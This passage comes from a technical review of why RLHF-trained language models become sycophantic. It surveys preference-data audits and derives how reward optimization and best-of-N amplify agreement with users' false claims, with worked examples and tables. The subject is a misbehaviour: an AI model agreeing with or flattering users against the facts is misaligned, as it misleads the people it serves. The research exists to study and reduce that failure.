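In a second study, Sharma and colleagues used only cases in which the user was wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA (a set of questions that people often answer falsely) and a podcast about health myths. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked those. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 gave that each one was true. The easiest level includes the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun is yellow when viewed from space.

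For each misconception, they prepared three replies to a user who stated it and asked for a comment. The first, written by hand, corrected the user without explanation. The second also explained why the claim was wrong. The third agreed with the user as convincingly as possible. To get it, they had a language model write 4,096 sycophantic replies and kept the one a preference model scored highest.

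The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but at the hardest level it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. The large difference between the two kinds of correction suggests that the 95% figure is largely due to explanation. The bare correction was compared with a developed argument picked from 4,096 candidates, and a preference model that rewarded explanations and ignored the user's beliefs might have ranked the replies the same way. The 45% figure is harder to account for this way, though again only the sycophantic reply was picked from many attempts.

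Neither percentage can be converted into B or a reward gap, because each is the share of misconceptions on which one reply scored higher, regardless of the margin. The difficulty levels also reflect what Claude 2 got wrong, so its preference model may have scored some false replies highly because it had learned the same falsehoods.

Sharma and colleagues therefore gave people the same choice between the sycophantic reply and the explained correction. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, without access to the internet. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because they sometimes preferred the sycophantic reply, collecting more labels of the same kind would teach the preference model some of the same errors.

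These crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they had no belief of their own at stake unless they shared the user's. Their choices are therefore probably better evidence of how well people can judge a persuasive argument on an unfamiliar subject than of whether people like to hear that they are right.

### Agreement in three preference datasets

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It examines three public datasets with different kinds of labelers. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers play the role of the user. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to an open platform vote between two responses, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values, people from five countries choose the best of four responses.

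The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user makes at least one claim. A language model judged whether the claim was valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or impossible to verify. It also graded how each response treated the claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The gap is the percentage of pairs in which labelers preferred the more agreeable response on this scale, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

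| Dataset | Gap (points) | Preferred response more agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Tie | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Ties are the most common result in every dataset, and they shrink the gaps. Without them, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena (log odds of about 0.36) and 52% of the time in Community Alignment (about 0.1). These numbers aren't estimates of B, because they cover true claims as well as false ones and count any difference in agreeableness, such as that between a strong and a mild challenge.

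The language model's judgments are fairly noisy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the grading with two other models, and any two of the three gave the same verdict on which response was more agreeable, counting ties, for only 54% to 61% of response pairs. The gap was still positive in every dataset with all three models. It was between 7 and 11 points for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and at most 3.4 points for Community Alignment.

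A preference for agreement is harmless, and often right, when the user's claim is true. The gaps for particular kinds of claims are therefore more informative than the totals:

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
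| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validating responses is often largest where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF well, but in Chatbot Arena the largest gap in the table (+23.4) is for moral claims that the grader judged invalid, such as a mistaken view of who is to blame in a quarrel. Labelers in Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way on the same kind of claim (−2.3). Some of these cells may be small, since the researchers report any with more than 100 pairs. With about 100 pairs, sampling error alone would be around 7 points, which could account for the +3.4 and the −2.3, but not for the difference between −2.3 and +23.4.

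Labelers also favored validating responses more strongly when users seemed closed to disagreement. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the gap was 21.8 points with such users and 13.4 with users who seemed open to disagreement. For invalid claims from open users, it was −3.5, so labelers slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The stakes had no consistent effect. From low to high stakes, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

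The gap in Community Alignment varies more than its total suggests. Among labelers in the United States, it was 10.1 points for invalid factual claims and only 3.4 for valid ones, the reverse of the pattern in HH-RLHF. For contested claims that users made about themselves, it was −14.2. The figure for invalid factual claims comes from 375 pairs, drawn from about 125 choices among four responses, so it could easily be off by several points.

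The closest equivalent in this audit to a mixed pair on a false-stance prompt is a pair in which exactly one response agrees inappropriately, meaning that it fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that preferred responses were more likely to do this than rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They consider this effect weak, but at least 80% of pairs in every dataset are ties on this measure, and ties provide no evidence about which response labelers choose when only one agrees inappropriately. In HH-RLHF, labelers preferred the inappropriately agreeing response in 8.8% of pairs and rejected it in 6.4%, so they chose it 58% of the time when only one response had this fault. The figure is 55% for Chatbot Arena and 50% for Community Alignment.

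A 58% win rate corresponds to log odds of about 0.3. On this evidence, B is more likely positive than negative for the typical uncorrected claim in HH-RLHF, and about zero in Community Alignment. The inference is loose because the two responses usually differ in other ways, and the one that leaves a false claim alone may be more useful in other respects. Grading errors would tend to push the win rate toward 50%, hiding part of any real preference.

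Labelers also disliked responses that wrongly challenged valid claims. In Chatbot Arena, when exactly one of the two responses did this, they chose the other 74% of the time. A reward model that can't check the claims may learn from this sound preference to penalize challenges in general, and so favor agreement even when labelers have no bias toward it.

### Tone and substance

Many requests for personal advice contain no claim that can be checked. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) widen the definition of sycophancy to cover such requests. They call a response socially sycophantic if it excessively protects the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. A response might do this by offering comfort without criticism, hedging its advice, suggesting only ways to cope with a bad situation, or accepting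 a doubtful premise.

They measured these four behaviors in preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets. Preferred responses contained significantly more emotional validation and indirect language. Preferred and rejected responses did not differ significantly in how often they limited their advice to coping or accepted the user's framing. A later version of the paper, *ELEPHANT* (2026), still concludes that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe its results, which come from four datasets, as significant but small.

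The split matters because Cheng and colleagues class emotional validation and indirect language as expression, and the other two behaviors as content. Of the four, accepting the user's framing is closest to agreement as defined here, and labelers showed no detectable preference for it. They seem to have rewarded a gentle tone. A correction can be gentle too, so this preference doesn't necessarily favor sycophancy in the narrow sense. It would if the base policy's agreeing responses tended to be warmer than its corrections, which seems likely, but the comparison didn't measure this.

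### A general taste or a local one

These findings may mean that people like flattery and that models learn to flatter from preference data. Sharma and colleagues' regression and the positive totals in all three datasets of the Meta audit lend some support to this view. Alternatively, the pressure toward agreement may depend on the claim, the user and how a project collects its labels.

The local reading fits the evidence better. If labelers had a general taste for flattery, it should appear in every dataset, and most clearly on invalid claims, where there is no other good reason to prefer agreement. In Community Alignment, the preference for agreement is close to zero overall and negative for several kinds of claims. Results in the study of advice also differed across the four behaviors, and the behaviors about content showed no effect.

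The pressure could still be harmful. In two of the three datasets, labelers chose the inappropriately agreeing response somewhat more often than the alternative, and Chatbot Arena voters especially favored responses that validated invalid moral claims. The theory applies to each prompt separately, so a bias confined to certain prompts can still give agreement a higher reward there, even though an average across the dataset would hide it.

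How the data are collected may matter as much as who labels them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a visitor to Chatbot Arena picks a personal favorite, while a Community Alignment labeler may be thinking more explicitly about values. The datasets also differ in content, with claims about the user's own character or abilities appearing in about 37% of Community Alignment examples and about 10% of Chatbot Arena examples. Content can't be the whole explanation, because the gaps also differ within a single kind of claim. But nobody has given the same pairs to labelers under different instructions, so the effect of the protocol is still a guess.

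Studies of trained models provide another, indirect check. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models before and after preference training, using three tests of sycophancy. Sycophancy rose in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. If the preference data strongly and generally favored flattery, sycophancy should have risen in more of them. But the study measured the effect of whole training stages, so it can't show how much the labels themselves favored agreement.

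### Why labelers might favor agreement

The studies above record what labelers chose. The reasons are mostly conjecture. Shapira and colleagues suggest two.

The first is support for the user. A labeler may know that the user is wrong and still prefer the reply that seems kinder or spares the user embarrassment. The preference for emotional validation in advice data is consistent with this, as is the stronger preference for it when users seem closed to disagreement. But no study here asked labelers for their reasons, and a labeler who rewards kindness may not be willing to give up accuracy for it.

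The other reason is that the labeler shares the user's misconception, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. Such a labeler needn't care whether the reply agrees with the user. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat will choose the reply that says so, even if the user had suggested the correct answer. In the earlier example with two hints, this changes the pull of the content but not the pull of agreement. B still rises on the false-stance prompt because the labeler and the user hold the same false belief there. The crowdworkers who did worse on harder misconceptions may have shared some of them or found the false argument more convincing.

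Self-agreement should matter most when people label responses to their own prompts. Suppose that 30% of a population holds a misconception, and that people choose the reply agreeing with it 90% of the time if they hold it and 10% of the time if they don't. Independent labelers from this population then choose the agreeing reply 34% of the time, and B is about −0.7. If the users who stated the misconception label the same replies instead, and they meant what they wrote, they choose the agreeing reply 90% of the time and B is about 2.2.

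Shapira and colleagues conjecture on these grounds that training on author-coupled labels, where the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, produces more sycophantic rewards and policies than training on independent labels, but they don't test this. One could test it directly by having prompt writers and strangers label the same pairs of responses, then comparing the resulting values of B.

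The existing evidence is only suggestive. Chatbot Arena collects votes from its own users, and it has the largest gap on invalid moral claims, where people may be especially attached to their own side. This roughly fits the conjecture, but Chatbot Arena also differs from the other datasets in its users, models and instructions. Independent labeling would not remove self-agreement entirely. Popular misconceptions are common among labelers too, and if more than half of them held the one in the example, B would be positive whoever did the labeling.

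A labeler's mental state could also bias the data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or distressing material changes what people reward while they label. They model each choice with Bradley-Terry, using scores that depend on the labeler's current state, and the reward model learns from the average over all states in the data. If the states vary randomly around a stable preference, they act much like noise, and a larger dataset reduces their effect, but if many labelers spend long periods under the same strain, the average shifts.

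Suppose rested labelers choose the more comforting of two replies 45% of the time, and strained labelers 65% of the time. If 10% of the labels come from strained people, the comforting reply wins 47% of comparisons. If 60% do, it wins 57%, and the reward model learns to favor it. More labels from the same workplace would only make the 57% estimate more precise. Checking whether labelers agree with each other wouldn't expose the problem, because people under the same strain would tend to make the same choices.

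This differs from a preference for agreement, since a strained labeler might reward a comforting reply whether or not it endorses the user's beliefs. Rewarding comfort would contribute to sycophancy only if comforting replies were also more likely to agree with the user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not measured such a shift. Most public evidence of psychological strain in this kind of work comes from people who moderate or label harmful content, with much less from people who rank chatbot responses.

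## How optimization amplifies what the reward favors

After training, the reward model's scores stay fixed while the policy changes. Suppose the reward model scores agreement above correction on some false-stance prompts, either because of a correlation in the data or because labelers preferred agreement. For the standard objective, one can then calculate exactly how optimization changes the rate of agreement, using only the base policy's responses, their rewards and β.

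### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base policy gives response y, and r(y) the reward of that response. The objective is the average reward minus the divergence from the base policy divided by β, and the policy that maximizes it is

π_β(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(β r) over the base policy's responses. Each response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

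The proof is short. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = (1/β) · [log(π_β(y)/π₀(y)) + log Z].

If one substitutes this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π, the base policy cancels and what remains is

(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π is π_β and negative otherwise, so π_β does better than every other policy. Shapira and colleagues prove the result this way, as does *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026).

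In the earlier example of two equally likely responses whose scores differ by 1, a shift to 90–10 was barely worth the penalty at β = 1. The formula shows that this shift goes too far, because the best policy multiplies the odds by only e, or about 2.7, and gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. At β = 0.5 the figure is 62%, and at β = 10 it is over 99.99%.

For any two responses, dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

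π_β(y) / π_β(y′) = [π₀(y) / π₀(y′)] · exp(β [r(y) − r(y′)]).

*GARDO* (2025), a paper about image generators, uses this form to explain reward hacking. If two responses have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base policy.

### The change as a covariance

Let g(y) be any number that describes a response, such as its length, or whether it agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues prove that

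(average of g under π_β) − (average of g under π₀) = Cov₀(g, exp(β r)) / Z.

Cov₀ is the covariance of g and exp(β r) over the base policy's responses, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if responses with a high g tend to have high rewards, as measured by exp(β r). If g is A, the average of g is the rate of agreement.

The covariance is over the base policy's responses because the optimal policy, π_β, produces the same responses and changes only how often each one appears. An average under π_β is an average over the base policy's responses with each one weighted by exp(β r)/Z. These weights average 1 under the base policy, so a behavior becomes more common exactly when the responses that show it have an average weight above 1.

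One can therefore predict the effect of optimization without training anything, by sampling responses from the base policy, scoring them and reweighting them. The prediction is harder at large β, because a few top-scoring responses carry most of the weight and a modest sample may miss them.

Now take the reward model that could detect only agreement and scored agreeing responses 1.05 higher. Suppose the base policy agrees with 30% of false claims, and set β to 1. The weight is exp(1.05), or 2.86, for agreeing responses and 1 for corrections, which gives

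Z = 0.3 × 2.86 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.56.

The average of A times the weight is 0.3 × 2.86 = 0.86, and the product of their averages is 0.3 × 1.56 = 0.47. The covariance is the difference, 0.39. Dividing it by Z gives 0.25, so sycophancy rises by 25 percentage points, from 30% to 55%.

### The odds of agreement

Because agreement is a yes-or-no property, there is a simpler way to do this calculation. Let m₁ be the mean of exp(β r) among the base policy's agreeing responses and m₀ the mean among its corrections. Then

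(odds of agreement under π_β) = (odds under π₀) × m₁ / m₀.

Agreement rises if m₁ is greater than m₀ and falls if it is smaller. If every agreeing response scores higher than every correction by the same amount, the ratio m₁/m₀ is the exponential of β times that gap. In the example, the odds of agreement start at 3 to 7. At β = 1, multiplying them by 2.86 gives the same 55% agreement rate as before. At β = 2, the factor is 8.2 and the rate is 78%.

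The same reward also raises agreement on true claims, where agreement is correct. Suppose that 80% of claims are true, and that the base policy agrees with 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so it is right 70% of the time on both. At β = 1, it agrees with 87% of true claims and 55% of false ones. Its overall accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, but its accuracy on false claims drops from 70% to 45%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that training had made the model more truthful.

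Weak preferences can also have large effects. In HH-RLHF, responses that inappropriately agree with the user have a 58% win rate. If this translated into a constant reward gap of 0.3, a 30% base rate of such responses would rise to 37% at β = 1 and to 90% at β = 10.

### When the base policy rarely agrees

How far the rate moves depends on where it starts. With the gap still at 1.05, the odds formula gives these results:

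| Agreement under the base policy | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 10% | 24% | 48% | 88% |
| 30% | 55% | 78% | 97% |
| 60% | 81% | 92% | 99% |

A base policy that agrees 1% of the time gains less than 2 percentage points at β = 1. Shapira and colleagues rewrite the change in the rate as

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the base policy's rate of agreement. They point out that p(1 − p) is close to zero if the base policy is confident in what it knows whatever the user thinks, and say that this effectively eliminates amplification.

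That is true at moderate β, but the protection is weaker than it sounds. The odds grow by the same factor whatever the base rate, and the table shows a rate of 1% reaching 40% at β = 4. The β needed to bring a rare behavior up to 50% grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, because the factor has to cancel the initial odds. With a gap of 1.05, the required β is about 4.4 for a base rate of 1% and about 13 for a base rate of one in a million.

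Reweighting can raise any rate except one of exactly zero, since any weight times zero is zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the base policy gives every option some probability, the optimal policy does too. Language models assign at least a tiny probability to every next word, so no reply has a probability of exactly zero. In practice, though, a response that appears once in a million samples may never come up during training, and an algorithm that learns from sampled responses can't reinforce one it never samples.

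### Weak optimization

When β is small, exp(β r) is approximately 1 + β r, and the change in the rate of agreement becomes

β · Cov₀(A, r) = β · p(1 − p) · (reward gap).

The sign of the reward gap therefore determines whether weak optimization raises or lowers agreement on a given prompt. Under the last section's ideal assumptions, the gap equals B, the mixed-pair bias statistic, so weak optimization makes the policy agree more often if labelers favor agreement in average log odds. In the worked example, the approximation gives a rise of 2.2 points at β = 0.1, and the exact formula gives about the same.

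Shapira and colleagues extend this to a set of prompts by averaging the covariance across them. This differs from averaging the reward gaps, because each gap is weighted by p(1 − p), which is largest when the base policy agrees half the time. Suppose the base policy agrees half the time on one prompt, where the gap is +0.5, and 5% of the time on another, where the gap is −1.5. The average gap is −0.5, but the covariances are about +0.13 and −0.07, so their average is positive and weak optimization increases sycophancy overall.

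"Small" is hard to define in advance, but a related formula shows what happens as β increases. Shapira and colleagues prove that the rate of agreement changes with β at a speed of

Cov_β(A, r),

the covariance between agreement and reward over the responses of the current policy, π_β. It equals the current value of p(1 − p) times the current reward gap. At β = 0 this is the weak-optimization result. At larger β the gap may be different, because optimization has also changed which agreeing responses and which corrections the policy tends to give.

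If g is the reward itself, the formula gives the variance of the reward, which can't be negative, so the average reward never falls as β grows. The divergence from the base policy never falls either, and *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) shows that it grows at a rate of β times the same variance. Average agreement, however, can rise at some values of β and fall at others. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same kind of covariance to argue that weakening optimization with a smaller β slows the movement of probability toward problem cases but can't guarantee that the movement stops or reverses.

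### When the average gap misleads

Shapira and colleagues give an example in which agreement first rises and then falls. Every agreeing response scores 1. Corrections score 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so their mean is 0.5, and the reward gap is +0.5 in favor of agreement. The means of the exponential weights are

m₁ = exp(β) and m₀ = 0.9 + 0.1 · exp(5β).

Let β be the strength of optimization. At β = 0.1, the average of exp(β × reward) is 1.105 for responses that agree with the user and 1.065 for those that don't, so agreement rises. At β = 0.5, the averages are 1.65 and 2.12, so agreement falls. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, the optimized policy agrees 30.8% of the time at β = 0.1, 25% at β = 0.5 and 7% at β = 1.

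The derivative form shows where agreement stops rising and starts to fall. As β grows, excellent corrections displace poor ones, rising from a tenth of all corrections to a fifth at β = 0.16. At that point, the mean reward of corrections has risen to 1, equal to that of agreement, and agreement peaks at only 30.9%. Beyond it, corrections have the higher mean reward, so agreement falls, returning to its starting rate by β = 0.3.

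Swapping the two groups gives a more worrying case. Every correction now scores 1, while agreeing responses score 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The reward gap is −0.5, and at β = 0.1 sycophancy falls slightly, from 30% to 29%, but it rises to 36% at β = 0.5 and 71% at β = 1. A developer who tested the reward with light optimization would see a small improvement, and might then optimize harder and produce a model that agrees most of the time. The rare high scorers could be unusually persuasive arguments for a false claim, or responses that the reward model scored too high by mistake.

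Unusually bad responses matter much less, because exp(β r) can't fall below zero. In an example from the last section, a fifth of the agreeing responses were so bad that B was slightly negative, so weak optimization reduces sycophancy, but only by a tiny amount and only for β below about 0.03. By β = 1 the policy has practically stopped giving the terrible responses, each good agreeing response has four times the weight of a correction, and the rate of sycophancy has risen from a base of 30% to 58%. Averages such as B and the reward gap can therefore be poor predictors of what stronger optimization does.

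Scores need not have extreme tails for this to happen. If the rewards in both groups follow normal distributions, the logarithm of m₁/m₀ is

β · (reward gap) + (β²/2) · (variance of agreeing rewards − variance of correcting rewards).

The second term grows faster than the first, so at large β optimization favors the group whose rewards vary more. Suppose the mean reward is 0.3 higher for agreeing responses than for corrections, and the standard deviation is 0.8 for agreeing responses and 1 for corrections. Agreement is then more common than under the base policy until β reaches about 1.7, and less common beyond that.

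Real rewards have a maximum, so in the limit of very large β the policy produces only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. It then agrees with the user only if that response does.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N draws from the base policy, also amounts to a reweighting. For a given response y, let U(y) be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than y. If y is one of the N draws, it wins when the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability U(y)^(N−1). Since y could be any of the N draws, best-of-N multiplies its probability by N · U(y)^(N−1). The same argument as before then gives the theorem of Shapira and colleagues:

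(average of g under best-of-N) − (average of g under π₀) = N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1)).

At N = 4, the weight is 4 for the best response, 0.5 for one in the middle and 0.06 for one that outscores only a quarter of the others. The theorem is exact if no two draws tie for the highest reward, because it describes what the sampling procedure does, whereas the exponential formula describes a policy that training only approaches.

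If every agreeing response outscores every correction, best-of-N returns a correction only if all N draws are corrections. A base rate of 30% therefore becomes

1 − 0.7^N,

which is 51% at N = 2, 76% at N = 4 and 99.7% at N = 16. The reward model that scores only agreement has this effect. (Its agreeing responses all tie with each other, but any of them would be an agreeing response, so the result is unchanged.) In this case, best-of-4 has about the same effect as training with β = 1.9.

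Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards, so agreeing responses that lead by 0.01 are selected as often as ones that lead by 10. It also can't make any response more than N times as likely, which makes it safer than strong training when agreement is rare. At N = 4, a base rate of 1% can't rise above 4%, however high the rewards.

Because best-of-N uses only the ranks of the scores, it can respond very differently from the exponential formula to the same reward. In the earlier example, agreeing responses score 1 and a tenth of corrections score 5. If the base rate of agreement is 30%, the exponential formula never raises it by as much as one percentage point. Under best-of-N, agreement is 47% at N = 2 and peaks at 60% at N = 5, because most draws of five contain an agreeing response but no excellent correction. It falls back below 30% only at N = 17.

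For N = 2, the theorem simplifies. If w is the share of mixed pairs in which the reward model scores the agreeing response higher, the change in agreement is p(1 − p)(2w − 1). For a given p, the change therefore depends only on this win rate, not on the average gap in scores. The win rate must be calculated from the reward model's scores because it can differ from the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred agreement.

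### Typicality bias

Besides features that the reward favors, optimization can amplify the base policy's own tendencies. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) study why chatbots give repetitive answers. When they asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it told the same one about a fork in the road each time. They attribute much of the repetition to typicality bias, labelers' tendency to prefer familiar and predictable text. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text that is easy to process as better and more truthful.

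A language model's own probabilities are a convenient measure of how predictable a text is, so Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π₀(y),

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels. Here r_true is the real quality of the response and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum turns the second term into a power of the base probability:

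π_β(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + αβ) · exp(β r_true(y)).

(They write the exponent as 1 + α/β because their β is the inverse of the one here.) If αβ = 1, the exponent is 2, and a response that was twice as likely as an equally good alternative becomes four times as likely. As the exponent grows, the policy converges on the most typical response among those of equal quality.

To measure α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated individual responses. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more likely response in each pair also had the higher rating for overall helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. Estimates from all 28,283 pairs, adjusted statistically for correctness, were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

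These numbers can't go directly into the exponent. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. For two responses of 200 tokens each, 0.57 per unit of the average corresponds to about 0.003 per unit of the total, so at β = 10 the exponent would be about 1.03, not 6.7. The bias can still matter, because long responses differ greatly in total probability. If one response averages 0.1 more log probability per token than the other, the bias multiplies its odds by about 1.8 at β = 10.

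It is also unclear how much of α is bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or relevance, and the clearer, more relevant one is probably also more predictable. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and compared the probabilities that five base models assigned to the responses. The preferred response had the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. That test didn't control for correctness, and one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains judgments by GPT-4 instead of people.

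Repetitive output may also have causes other than typicality bias. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the optimal policy tends to concentrate on few responses in common settings, such as when the KL penalty is weak or when correct answers all earn the same reward. But a loss of variety isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the dataset, output can be more varied than the texts the model is supposed to imitate.

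### Two kinds of amplification

Without typicality bias, optimization doesn't favor common responses over rare ones. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes training with the divergence penalty as preserving the base policy while tilting it by the reward. If all responses receive the same reward, the policy doesn't change. A constant reward for agreement multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor whether the base policy agrees 1% or 60% of the time.

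Under typicality bias, the factor depends on the base policy. If a prompt has only two possible replies of equal quality, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, an exponent of 2 squares the odds of agreement. A base agreement rate of 60% rises to 69%, while a rate of 30% falls to 16%. In this simple case, typicality bias makes a model more sycophantic only on prompts where it already agrees more than half the time.

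The outcome can differ when there are many possible replies, because the exponent applies to each reply separately. Suppose the base policy agrees using three stock phrases, each with a probability of 10%, and corrects the user using 70 wordings, each with a probability of 1%. Squaring these probabilities and renormalizing raises agreement from 30% to 81%, though no labeler preferred agreement as such. The covariance theorem still applies, because each agreeing reply is ten times as likely as each correction, so typicality bias makes its reward higher by α · log 10, or about 2.3α.

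Zhang and colleagues don't address whether real agreeing replies are more predictable than corrections. It seems plausible for short replies, since "yes, you're right" has fewer variants than an explanation of what the user got wrong. One could check by comparing the base policy's log probabilities for agreeing replies and corrections on the same prompts.

### Exact optimum and expressive policy

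The exponential formula assumes that training finds the exact optimum. Real algorithms take a limited number of steps and may stop well short of it, which usually means less amplification than the formula predicts for the same β. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, point out that developers also estimate the divergence from sampled responses and often clip each sample's contribution to keep training stable. Once a response is so much more likely than under the base policy that its contribution reaches the limit, making it even more likely doesn't increase its measured penalty per sample. The policy can then move further toward high-reward responses than the formula allows, and using more data doesn't remove the discrepancy.

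Amplification still occurs without the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyzes training that maximizes average reward alone, and finds that under idealized learning dynamics, the log ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes changes linearly with training time. In the simplest dynamics of this kind, the log probability of each response grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. After training for time t, the policy is then exactly π_β with β = t, so training longer has the same effect as increasing the optimization strength.

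The other main assumption is that the policy is expressive enough to adopt the best distribution for each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one can change its behavior on others. Suppose 80% of prompts contain true claims and the rest contain false ones, and the correct response always earns 2.2 more reward than the incorrect one. An expressive policy that starts by agreeing with 30% of false claims would drop to about 5% at β = 1. A policy that can't distinguish true claims from false ones must agree equally often with both. For this policy, agreeing gains 2.2 on 80% of prompts and loses 2.2 on the other 20%, an average gain of 1.32. If it also starts at 30% agreement, its best rate at β = 1 is 62% for true and false claims alike, even though correcting a false claim always earns more reward than agreeing with it.

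## Measurements of amplification

If the theory is right, optimization should raise the rate of agreement on prompts where the reward favors agreement and lower it where the reward favors correction. A full test needs the reward gap on each prompt and the rate of agreement before and after optimization. Published experiments usually report only some of these measurements. For the best-known case, an update to GPT-4o, the developer published an explanation but no figures.

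### How often reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps on trivia questions, common misconceptions and algebra problems. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, as in the muscle question, and in others the user challenges an answer the chatbot has already given.

For each prompt, a language model wrote 128 replies, 64 under each of two system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation). One system prompt told the model to support the user's stance and never acknowledge that the stance could be wrong, which produced agreeing replies. The other told it to put factual accuracy first, which produced corrections. The experiment used two different language models to write the replies, so that the results wouldn't depend on one model's tendencies.

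Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher mean reward. This share was similar for all three models, so size made little difference in this range. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The reward favors correction on most prompts, but it still favors agreement on 30–40% of them. That isn't much better than random scoring, which would favor agreement on about half.

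Part of the reason may be that small reward models don't know the answers. Shapira and colleagues measured the gap only on prompts that contain the user's stance. A reward model that has wrongly learned that muscle turns into fat would favor a reply that says so, whatever the user suggested. Changing the hint, as in the invariance test, would separate this kind of error from a preference for agreement. This distinction isn't needed to predict amplification, but it is needed to show that reward models have learned to favor agreement itself.

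The system prompts may also have changed more than which side a reply takes. A model instructed to support the user probably writes in a warmer and more confident tone, and the reward models may score that tone higher. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and didn't control for length or sentiment. The error could also go the other way, because a model told never to admit doubt may argue less convincingly than one that agrees without being told to, which would lower the scores of the agreeing replies. Either way, the measured gap may differ from the gap for replies that the base policy would write without such instructions.

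Some of the prompts also fit the question poorly. In 1,817 of the 8,339 prompts, the user suggests the correct answer. If the 30–40% includes these, some of the positive gaps come from rewarding agreement with something true. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the chatbot's favorite color and suggests blue, which isn't a false claim.

Finally, the share of prompts on which the agreeing reply scores higher does not measure how much higher it scores, and collecting equal numbers of agreeing and correcting replies hides how often a model would agree without being instructed to. Amplification depends on both.

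### Selecting responses by their reward

To test whether the gaps predict behavior, Shapira and colleagues sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to each group. The replies now came from a different model, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on example answers. As N grew, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one.

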